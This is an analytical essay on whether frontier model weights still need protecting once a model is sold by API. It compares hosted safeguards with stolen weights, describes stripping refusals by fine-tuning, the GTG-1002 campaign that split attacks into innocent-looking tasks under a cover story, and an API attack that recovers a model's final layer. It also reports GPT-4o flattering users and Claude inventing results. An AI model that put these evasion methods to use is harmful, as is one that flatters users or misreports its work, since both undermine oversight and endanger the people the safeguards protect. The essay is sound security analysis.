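# Does Securing Model Weights Still Matter After a Frontier Model Is Released by API?

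## What is the argument that release makes weights less worth stealing?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and a much smaller body of code combines them with the text a user types in. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until it predicts that text well. Anyone who has the finished weights and the code can run the model, given enough computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models of their day) secret and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

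Weights attract thieves because someone who steals a copy avoids the high cost of training and pays only the much smaller cost of running the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one.

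Once the model is on sale, though, a customer can get its answers for a few dollars, so a spy agency seems to have less reason to steal the weights, and the developer less reason to spend heavily on protecting them. If so, developers should move security effort from models on sale to models that customers cannot use yet. This argument sounds close to common sense, but it needs five premises and depends on the word "released", which people in this field use in two senses.

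### What an API call hands over

An API call begins when the customer's software sends text to a server run by the developer or a cloud company. The server splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights, which produces a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete, then sends the answer back.

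The weights stay in the server's memory while the model answers a request. A thousand-token answer is about 750 words, or four to five kilobytes of text. RAND describes frontier weights as terabytes of data, and even one terabyte is some two hundred million times the size of that answer. The answer is text produced using the weights, not a portion of them. A customer can infer things about a model from many answers, and RAND includes such attacks in its list of ways to steal or mimic weights, but ordinary use of the API does not deliver a copy.

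Researchers call an API customer's access black-box, meaning that the customer sees what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box access means also seeing the weights and the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Someone who holds the weights can also change them, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, because some APIs give customers more than plain text without handing over the weights. RAND notes that some developers' APIs also return the probabilities of tokens, or let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers.

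Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some companies control how customers deal with the helper, while others offer helpers that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Cappos was describing models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but a thief who steals secret weights is in much the same position, without the developer's consent.

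### From internal use to published weights

A frontier model can pass through four stages, though few go through all of them.

Companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them, according to Acharya and Delaney in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the spring of 2026, lists several kinds of models that are never released. These include models that a company builds only for its own workflows and "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual trained refusals so that staff can test what the model can do. A company can therefore sell one version of a model while keeping a more permissive version in-house, so a product being on sale doesn't mean that every version of the model has been released.

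The next stage is limited release to selected partners, which has become much more important in 2026. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that since April, Anthropic has restricted its Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners. Anthropic's partner Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. In June OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small number of entities that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this limited release to pressure from the Trump administration. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 also set up a voluntary review in which the government can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, as America First Policy Institute's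 *Expert Insights* describes. A model in limited release still counts as unreleased for this argument, because general customers cannot use it.

The next stage is general release by API, where most of the leading American models stop. The last stage is publishing the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Moonshot, a Chinese company, has published the weights of Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model.

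People call a model "released" or "publicly available" at either of the last two stages, but the difference between those stages matters a great deal for theft. RAND states that once a developer has made a model publicly available, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". RAND is referring to what people often call open-sourcing, where anyone can download the weights and there is nothing left to steal, so its statement doesn't cover models whose weights stay secret. Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney use the term more broadly in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece that The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, ran in the first half of 2025. They describe ChatGPT as "publicly available", although the weights behind its main models were secret. From here on, a released model is one that general customers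 can use by API while its weights stay secret.

### The argument, premise by premise

Everything turns on what a theft adds to what the thief could have had anyway. Call this the marginal gain:

marginal gain = value of the stolen weights to the thief − value of the thief's best alternative

The alternatives to stealing a model's weights include buying API access, training an imitation on the model's answers, downloading an open-weight rival, and using a model of one's own. As an invented example, suppose a group values the weights at 100, API access at 70 and the best open-weight rival at 85. Stealing the weights gains the group 15 over using the rival, and it must weigh that gain against the cost and risk of the break-in. Now suppose the model is still a few months from release, so there is no API access, and the best open-weight rival is worth only 60 to the group. The weights are still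 worth 100, so the gain rises to 40. The gain also varies between thieves because they don't all have the same alternatives.

With that in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone can buy the abilities of a released model.
2. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, copies much of the rest.
3. Open-weight rivals match a released model within months.

So stealing the weights of a released model gains a thief little.

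4. An unreleased model offers abilities that nobody can buy.
5. Security effort is limited, and a developer can aim it at particular models.

So developers should shift security effort from released models to unreleased ones.

Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of a released model. Its substantive claim is that the useful part of a model is its "abilities", meaning what it can do for a customer, and that customers can already buy these through the API.

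Premise 2 concerns what a customer cannot simply buy, chiefly a model to own and run independently. To distil a model, a rival sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. American developers report that this happens on a large scale. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence in February 2026 of systematic campaigns by Chinese AI companies to extract capabilities from their models.

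Premise 3 requires an estimate of the gap between secret and open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and says the gap has held for several years and will probably persist. Covino and Delaney cite estimates of seven to ten months for a different gap, the one between Chinese and American AI in early 2025. The two gaps overlap because many strong open-weight models are Chinese.

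Premise 4 is again partly a matter of definition. Its force comes from the further claim that unreleased models are better than anything on sale. Acharya and Delaney do say that internal systems may be significantly ahead of the public frontier, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The premise is not quite true during a limited release, because a few selected partners have access.

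Premise 5 claims that a developer's effort is limited and that the developer can direct it at one model and away from another. OpenAI illustrates the first claim. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites one person as saying that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Those engineers are presumably no longer doing their previous work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in its security programme. The second claim is about how computer systems work, and staffing figures can't establish it.

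The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that defenders should put their effort wherever a thief stands to gain most. Premises 1 to 4 are about what thieves gain, so without this assumption they don't lead to the final conclusion about what defenders should do.

### A scale for security effort

RAND's five security levels make "more effort" and "less effort" somewhat more definite. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, and defined each level by the kind of attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

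| Level | Attacker that the system can likely stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
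| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The most capable states, on the handful of targets they want most |

RAND words the top level more cautiously than the others, saying that one "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most such operations. Its benchmarks rise steeply, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the developer also keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where it needs them for production use. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly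 SL3 in the spring of 2026, which would leave them exposed to hackers working for a capable state.

Shifting effort might mean raising unreleased models to SL4 while released ones stay at SL3, or it might mean letting released models drop to SL2 to free up resources for the unreleased ones.

### Who holds the argument, and how much of it

Covino and Delaney come closest to the headline version. They write that "the real risk" to American interests is the theft of unreleased internal models, although models like ChatGPT get the attention. Their reasoning is similar to premise 4. They argue that internal models are the frontier, and that China could use them for military and cyber operations or to speed up its own AI research. But they say nothing about easing the protection of models already on sale. They recommend more protection all round, with intelligence agencies warning developers about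 foreign hacking, federal agencies publishing security guidance, and the president designating AI as critical infrastructure. They also give distillation almost the opposite role from the one it has in premise 2, since they worry that Chinese companies would steal an internal model and then distil it into smaller, cheaper ones.

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post about the motives of different thieves, supplies more of the reasoning. He writes that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". This is a conditional version of premise 3, and Banerjee offers it as a reason to doubt that other states would pay much for stolen weights. He does not apply it to every use of them. He sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model if it would speed up the thief's own AI research; otherwise,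 he thinks it may be less worth stealing. He draws no conclusion about where security effort should go. He also says he wrote the post hastily, with seven minutes of dictation and an hour of polishing, so it would be unfair to hold him to every word.

So neither source defends the whole argument from premise 1 to the final conclusion. The weaker version of that conclusion is that developers should guard unreleased models more closely than they do now, and the stronger version is that they should guard released models less closely than they do now. Covino and Delaney argue for the weaker version, and so does *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which proposes a stricter standard for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model.

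One can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger. The first half of premise 5 connects them. If a developer has a fixed number of security engineers and a fixed tolerance for inconvenience, every hour spent securing an unreleased model is taken from some other task, and protecting released models is an obvious candidate. If the security budget can grow, the developer can take the extra hours from product development and keep protecting released models as well as before. The stronger claim also needs premises 1 to 3 in a way that the weaker one does not. Someone could think that a thief gains a great deal by stealing a released model and still want better security for the next one.

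### What there is to lose

Whether securing a released model "matters" depends on whose loss is at stake, and thefts can cause at least three kinds.

Theft could reduce the developer's revenue, since customers might leave if the thief, or somebody who buys from the thief, offered the same model for less. Banerjee doubts this would happen, because a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to undercut OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for a stolen model that is not yet on sale and performs unusually well for its price, but even then he expects the developer to release its own best model and win on cost.

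Another is a country's lead time, meaning how many months its developers are ahead of a rival country's. This is the loss Covino and Delaney have in mind, and premise 3 addresses it most directly, since both are measured in months. If a rival is six months behind and steals a model that open-weight developers will match in six months, the theft closes the gap for about six months, or longer if the thief uses the model to build better ones.

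The remaining loss is to public safety. Somebody could use the stolen model to do serious harm that the developer's safeguards (trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring) would have made harder. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the security levels, whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them. Nevo thought the point was relevant to strategic competition between countries, although he added that a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would have been. He thought it hardly mattered for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after the developer has built a better one.

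## What do stolen weights allow that the API blocks?

Premise 1 is that anyone can buy the abilities of a released model. This is nearly true for a customer who wants help with a contract or a website, because the developer has no reason to withhold anything. It is much less true for someone who wants to do harm, because developers put several safeguards between a released model and its users. Most of these safeguards run as separate software on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them.

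### One harmful request

Suppose a criminal group wants a frontier model to write an exploit for a popular web browser, meaning code that uses a flaw in the browser to take control of the user's computer. The group picks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026.

Before it can ask anything, the group needs an account. Anthropic serves only certain countries, so a group based elsewhere has to hide its location or use somebody else's account. (Companies that open fraudulent accounts to distil a model face the same obstacle.)

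Filters then screen the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes a two-stage cyber filter. A probe, a detector that reads the intermediate numbers the model computes, screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and whether the system blocks it depends on both results. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request fails unless the customer has opted for the same fallback.

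If a harmful request gets past the filters, the model may still refuse it. Developers train their models to decline such requests, so this safeguard is in the weights. If the model does answer, many developers run another filter on the answer before the customer sees it.

The developer also keeps a record of API use. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. Anthropic can close an account when it finds misuse. *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, though most of those presumably had nothing to do with hacking. A separate Anthropic study, covering the year to March 2026, examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity.

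Now suppose the group has stolen the weights and runs them on its own computers.

| Step | On the developer's servers | On the thief's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Account and region checks | The group must disguise itself or steal an account | Gone |
| Input filter | Blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model | Gone |
| Trained refusal | The model may decline | Still there at first, but the thief can train it away |
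| Output filter | Can stop a harmful answer | Gone |
| Logging | The developer can review what the group asked | Gone |
| Ban | Ends the group's access | Gone |

The filters work only if the person running the model turns them on, so a thief can leave them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external safeguards of this kind as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

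The better the API's safeguards work, the more a thief gains by running the model without them. In ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns of work on average. They might flag fewer attempts by real attackers, who would try to hide their purpose.

### The product on sale and the full model

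Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but runs without the filters that restrict Fable 5's work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers it only to a small number of vetted partners.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters fired consistently across its cyber tests, so Fable 5 performed almost the same as the weaker Opus 4.8. The difference in performance between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore a rough measure of the capability that the filters block for general customers.

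| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, roughly what Fable 5 delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Steps completed towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model found a flaw and could at least use it to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

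The gap is very large for turning Firefox crashes into exploits but small for reproducing known flaws. A customer can therefore buy much of the model's cyber ability, but the abilities the API blocks are mostly those an attacker would want. The 88.4% isn't a success rate against real users, because Anthropic ran the Firefox test without several of the browser's defences, including its sandbox (a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested early versions of Mythos 5, judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. The model failed to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

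Anthropic similarly says that, in biology, unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Its strongest single piece of evidence is an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant pathology, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one, and the graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and designing a defence for crops differs from designing a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to make a new biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

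A Fable 5 customer who asks about such work gets a response from Opus 4.8 instead. The filter also catches many harmless questions, and thezvi describes its range as sometimes comically broad. Someone who stole the weights would not face this filter, as Anthropic acknowledges. It thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, and it names stealing the weights as one way. It doesn't believe such states are prioritising the attempt, and it doesn't rate the risk as higher than for other models on the market.

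Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Vetted life scientists can apply for looser biology safeguards, and a matching programme for cybersecurity is planned. Fable 5.1 now lets every customer search source code for vulnerabilities. Large business customers can buy a scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1, but they can't use the model directly. OpenAI divides access to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. If both versions run on one set of weights, as Anthropic's do, anyone who stole the public model would also have the restricted one.

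This is awkward for the whole argument, because "released" and "unreleased" describe products rather than the weights a thief would steal. Under the definitions used so far, Fable 5 is released and Mythos 5 is unreleased, but both use the same weights, so a thief would get both. Premise 1 is true of the abilities that Anthropic sells to everyone, but the weights also contain abilities that it doesn't sell to everyone.

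### How easily trained refusals come off

Stolen weights retain one safeguard, the model's trained tendency to refuse, but it is a weak obstacle because fine-tuning can undo it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, notes that researchers have removed safeguards with relatively few fine-tuning examples while keeping the model's full capabilities.

Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can experiment on them freely. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for such versions.

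A secret frontier model is larger than most of these, and its developer may have trained it differently, so the same results aren't certain. But there's no obvious reason why a stolen model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning when those of so many other models have not. Casper and colleagues say that a determined user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that resistance to tampering can at most make the job burdensome. They also point out that some experiments that removed safeguards this way used fine-tuning services that developers offer through their APIs, so having the weights isn't always necessary. But a developer can inspect what customers send to such a service, and can close it.

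The more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge for a thief to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

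How well filtering works seems to depend on the subject. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, it worked best when it removed whole areas of science, and several teams used it to cut models' knowledge of dangerous biology substantially. It did little to instil simple habits such as refusing harmful requests, and it worked poorly on very narrow scientific topics. One attempt involving gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI nevertheless reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its high capability thresholds. Perhaps the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous in the first place.

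Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can help at all in cybersecurity, because the knowledge needed to attack a system is so closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it.

Removing dangerous abilities from the weights is the safeguard most likely to survive a theft, but it would also make the model worse for Anthropic's most trusted customers. Anthropic wants to sell advanced biology help to vetted scientists and advanced cyber help to vetted defenders, and it can do that only if the weights contain those abilities. A developer that sells one set of weights at two levels of access has in effect chosen safeguards that no longer apply once the weights are stolen.

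### What the developer can no longer do

A developer can change a hosted model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not reliably stop people from using or sharing existing copies.

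A stolen copy is in the same position. If the developer discovers a year later that the model is better at some dangerous task than its tests suggested, the developer can tighten the filters on the hosted version, limit it to vetted users or withdraw it. None of these measures affects the stolen copy, which the developer may not even know exists.

Bengio and colleagues expect stolen closed weights to pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations" (Box 3.1 of their report). Open-weight models have few mitigations, but a developer that plans to publish its weights can prepare by filtering the training data, testing what malicious fine-tuning would achieve and letting small groups try the model first. A developer that plans to keep its weights secret has less reason to do any of this. A thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational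 pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models carefully. Closed models also tend to be more capable, so misusing them could do more harm.

Theft may be less harmful than publication in one respect, because the thief may keep the weights private. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the modified model at scale. Some thieves surely would, but an intelligence agency that stole a model for its own advantage would have good reason not to share it.

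These arguments rest on an analogy with open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so there is no known case that shows what a thief does with them.

### What monitoring has caught

The value of escaping a developer's monitoring depends on whether that monitoring catches anyone. There is decent evidence that it does, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's accounts of its own work.

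Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break cyberattacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Its operators told the model they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

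Anthropic's systems detected the operation in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, including at major technology companies and government agencies. Evidence also suggests that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations, which banning Claude accounts would not stop. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it's hard to say how long the group went unnoticed.

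If GTG-1002 had run stolen weights, Anthropic could not have detected the group's activity, banned its accounts or warned its targets. The victims might still have noticed the intrusions through their own defences. Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming for example to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and a stolen copy would have hindered the group in the same way.

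A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a broader account of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological misuse. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports for CNN that the users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic claims that the research could have supported the development of weapons, not that it caught people making them. CBS News notes that Anthropic could detect the activity partly because it runs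 its models on a closed system that it oversees. Such activity is much harder to detect when users run the weights on their own hardware.

The cases on conventional weapons show more clearly how far people can get before Anthropic stops them. One group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude at once, as a small team of software engineers, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but it has evidence that the group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

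Another team, in Russia, began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to develop a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic's account of the events ends in August, so the team lost access after at most three and a half months. By then it had loaded some of its software onto real circuit boards and tested it.

In all of these cases, Anthropic acted after the users had obtained some help. Its monitoring seems to do more to shorten misuse than to prevent it, which is still very useful when a project takes months. Anthropic also observes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes of this kind by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. If a group developing weapons had its own copy of the weights, detection would again depend on those methods.

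Anthropic can only report the misuse it found, and nobody knows how much it missed, so these cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate. They also involve the company's less capable models. The only case of misuse that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was an attempt at distillation. Fable's stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have had little time with it or hidden their misuse better.

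### When hosted safeguards fail

Every one of those users got something past Anthropic's safeguards. One could therefore object that an attacker who can fool the hosted model already has its abilities for the price of a subscription, and so has little reason to steal the weights. In partial support of this, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still got past safeguards at a high rate, even though developers had made them more robust.

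Their report dates from February 2026, and the newest filters look stronger. Anthropic calls breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, it says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) of critical severity. Anthropic is judging its own product, and failing to find a jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. Still, the objection is weaker against Fable than against the models that GTG-1002 used.

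Someone who gets around a hosted model's safeguards has to keep getting around them, whereas someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals once and never has to deal with an update. GTG-1002 had to divide its work into innocent-looking pieces and maintain its cover story, and the volume of its activity still gave it away. A developer that detects the misuse can close the accounts and change the filters so that the same trick stops working for everyone. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after the GTG-1002 campaign, and it recently introduced new ones for explosives and weapons development.

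Banning API users prevents some kinds of harm better than others. An attacker who needs only one answer can get it before being banned, so a successful jailbreak is about as useful as a stolen copy. If the work takes weeks, the attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly while the developer gathers more evidence of misuse. The most worrying projects tend to be long. Anthropic's biology tests, for instance, look at whether a model can help someone through the many steps that a weapon would require, because single answers matter less. Stolen weights therefore probably give attackers the greatest advantage in causing the harms that developers fear most.

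Stolen weights would let attackers keep their work secret, which is valuable in itself, particularly to states. Anyone who uses Claude for military work is sending plans to an American company that shares what it learns with governments. Anthropic could see that the Russian drone team kept using a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target. It also saw a Chinese military researcher, who was building software to suppress air defences, change the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. That researcher was running another model on an internal network alongside Claude. An attacker who cares mainly about privacy can run an open-weight model in the same way, if a weaker model is good enough. Stolen frontier weights would provide the same privacy with a more capable model.

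All this makes API access less useful to an attacker, and so increases the marginal gain from stealing the weights. But an attacker may get better access than the public API offers by stealing an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from one of the partners with access to Mythos would presumably give access to the model with its cyber safeguards lifted, and stealing one could be far easier than copying the weights out of a data centre. The activity would still pass through Anthropic's servers, though, and Anthropic could cancel the key as soon as it noticed.

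## What can be learned or built from the weights themselves?

An API customer buys a frontier model's answers, but a rival developer may want the model's design or a strong starting point for its own next model. Premise 1, that anyone can buy a released model's abilities, covers neither of these. Stolen weights partly provide both, though they reveal less about how to build a frontier model than one might expect.

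### What is in the file

A weight file holds matrices (large tables of numbers), and their sizes show much of the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together. GPT-3, whose design OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 12,288, the number of values it uses internally to represent each token. Someone who opened its weight file could recognise a 12,288 by 50,257 matrix as the layer that turns those values into a score for every token. They could also find the model's depth by counting the repeated blocks of matrices. Developers who keep their weights secret generally don't disclose even the total size of their newest models.

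A thief can't run a model without knowing its architecture, so any theft worth worrying about provides the architecture as well as the weights. A commenter on Banerjee's post about thieves' motives points out that a bare list of numbers would be harder to interpret than a saved program object that keeps the model's structure. Once the model runs, the thief can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on any input.

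The weights file does not contain the training code, the record of failed experiments, or most of the training recipe, such as how the developer mixed its data or graded the model's answers. It does contain traces of the training data, because models memorise some of it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted models, describes an attack that made ChatGPT repeat training data at about 150 times the normal rate. It also cites a large evaluation in which methods for testing whether a given passage was in a model's pre-training data did barely better than random guessing. A thief could therefore probably recover fragments of the data, but nowhere near all of it.

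The training recipe, which is missing from the weights file, matters a great deal. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared open-weight models of different ages on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Among models of the same size, scores rose by about two percentage points a month, so a model with 33 billion weights would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size from a year earlier. Li attributes such gains to better architectures and training recipes, and a thief can read only the architecture from the file.

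### When the weights hold the developer's secrets

Banerjee similarly writes that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", so a rival would gain few research insights from them. He makes an exception for a model that has learned its developer's secrets, either through training on internal documents or by continuing to learn after deployment. A thief could then ask the model about the developer's methods.

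The commenter doubts that developers put such secrets into training data, or that prompting would extract them. The evidence on whether prompting would work is mixed. Li finds that models tend to learn a fact only if many training documents state it, so a model would probably not learn a trick described in only one memo. But Zhou and colleagues judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk of extraction than pre-training data, because it is smaller and more repetitive. A company that fine-tuned a coding model heavily on its own software might well leave recognisable methods in the weights.

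This exception probably applies mainly to unreleased models. A developer has a strong reason to keep a model in-house if the model can reveal the developer's secrets, because API customers could prompt it for them too.

Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's methods as well. That seems right for an intruder with broad access to the company's network, but it is less obvious for someone who copies the weights from the servers that run the model for customers, since those servers need the weights but not research notes. *AI Security Priorities* lists weights, code and data as separate components to protect while a system is running. Stealing only the weights would give a thief one finished model but little idea how to make the next, while someone who stole only the methods would still have to pay for a training run.

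### What an API gives away

Customers can learn a little about the weights through the API alone. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. No one had previously extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model.

Their method exploits the last step of the model's calculation, which is a matrix multiplication:

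z = W · s

Here s is the list of internal numbers the model computes just before it answers (12,288 in GPT-3), W is the final layer, and z is the list of scores for all 50,257 tokens. Because every score comes from the much shorter list s, the scores can't vary freely. If an attacker collects score lists for more than 12,288 prompts, some must be combinations of others, and the number of independent lists gives the model's width. Further linear algebra on the same data yields W multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

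No API returned full lists of token scores, so Carlini and colleagues had to piece them together. OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens likelier. Each query could push four new tokens into the top five alongside a reference token, revealing their scores relative to it. With GPT-3's vocabulary, this basic method would take about 12,600 queries for each prompt, though the team found variants that needed fewer.

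The team measured only the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, which cost $200 for one version and $800 for the other. OpenAI confirmed the results. The team estimated that extracting the whole final layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000 respectively, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure.

Even a complete success would have delivered only a sliver of the model. On GPT-3's design, the final layer contains

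12,288 × 50,257 ≈ 0.62 billion numbers,

which is 0.35 per cent of 175 billion. The unknown square matrix leaves about 0.15 billion of these undetermined, so the attacker would really have learned nearer 0.27 per cent. The share is larger in small models such as ada, because the rest of a model usually grows faster than its final layer does. But nobody can run a model from its final layer alone. In a blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team answers the question of whether the attack could be extended to a whole model with "Probably not". The earlier layers contain non-linear steps, and even one of these breaks the method.

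Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before the team published, mainly by limiting requests that combined token biases with probabilities. The changes made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic's API was never vulnerable, because it didn't offer token biases.

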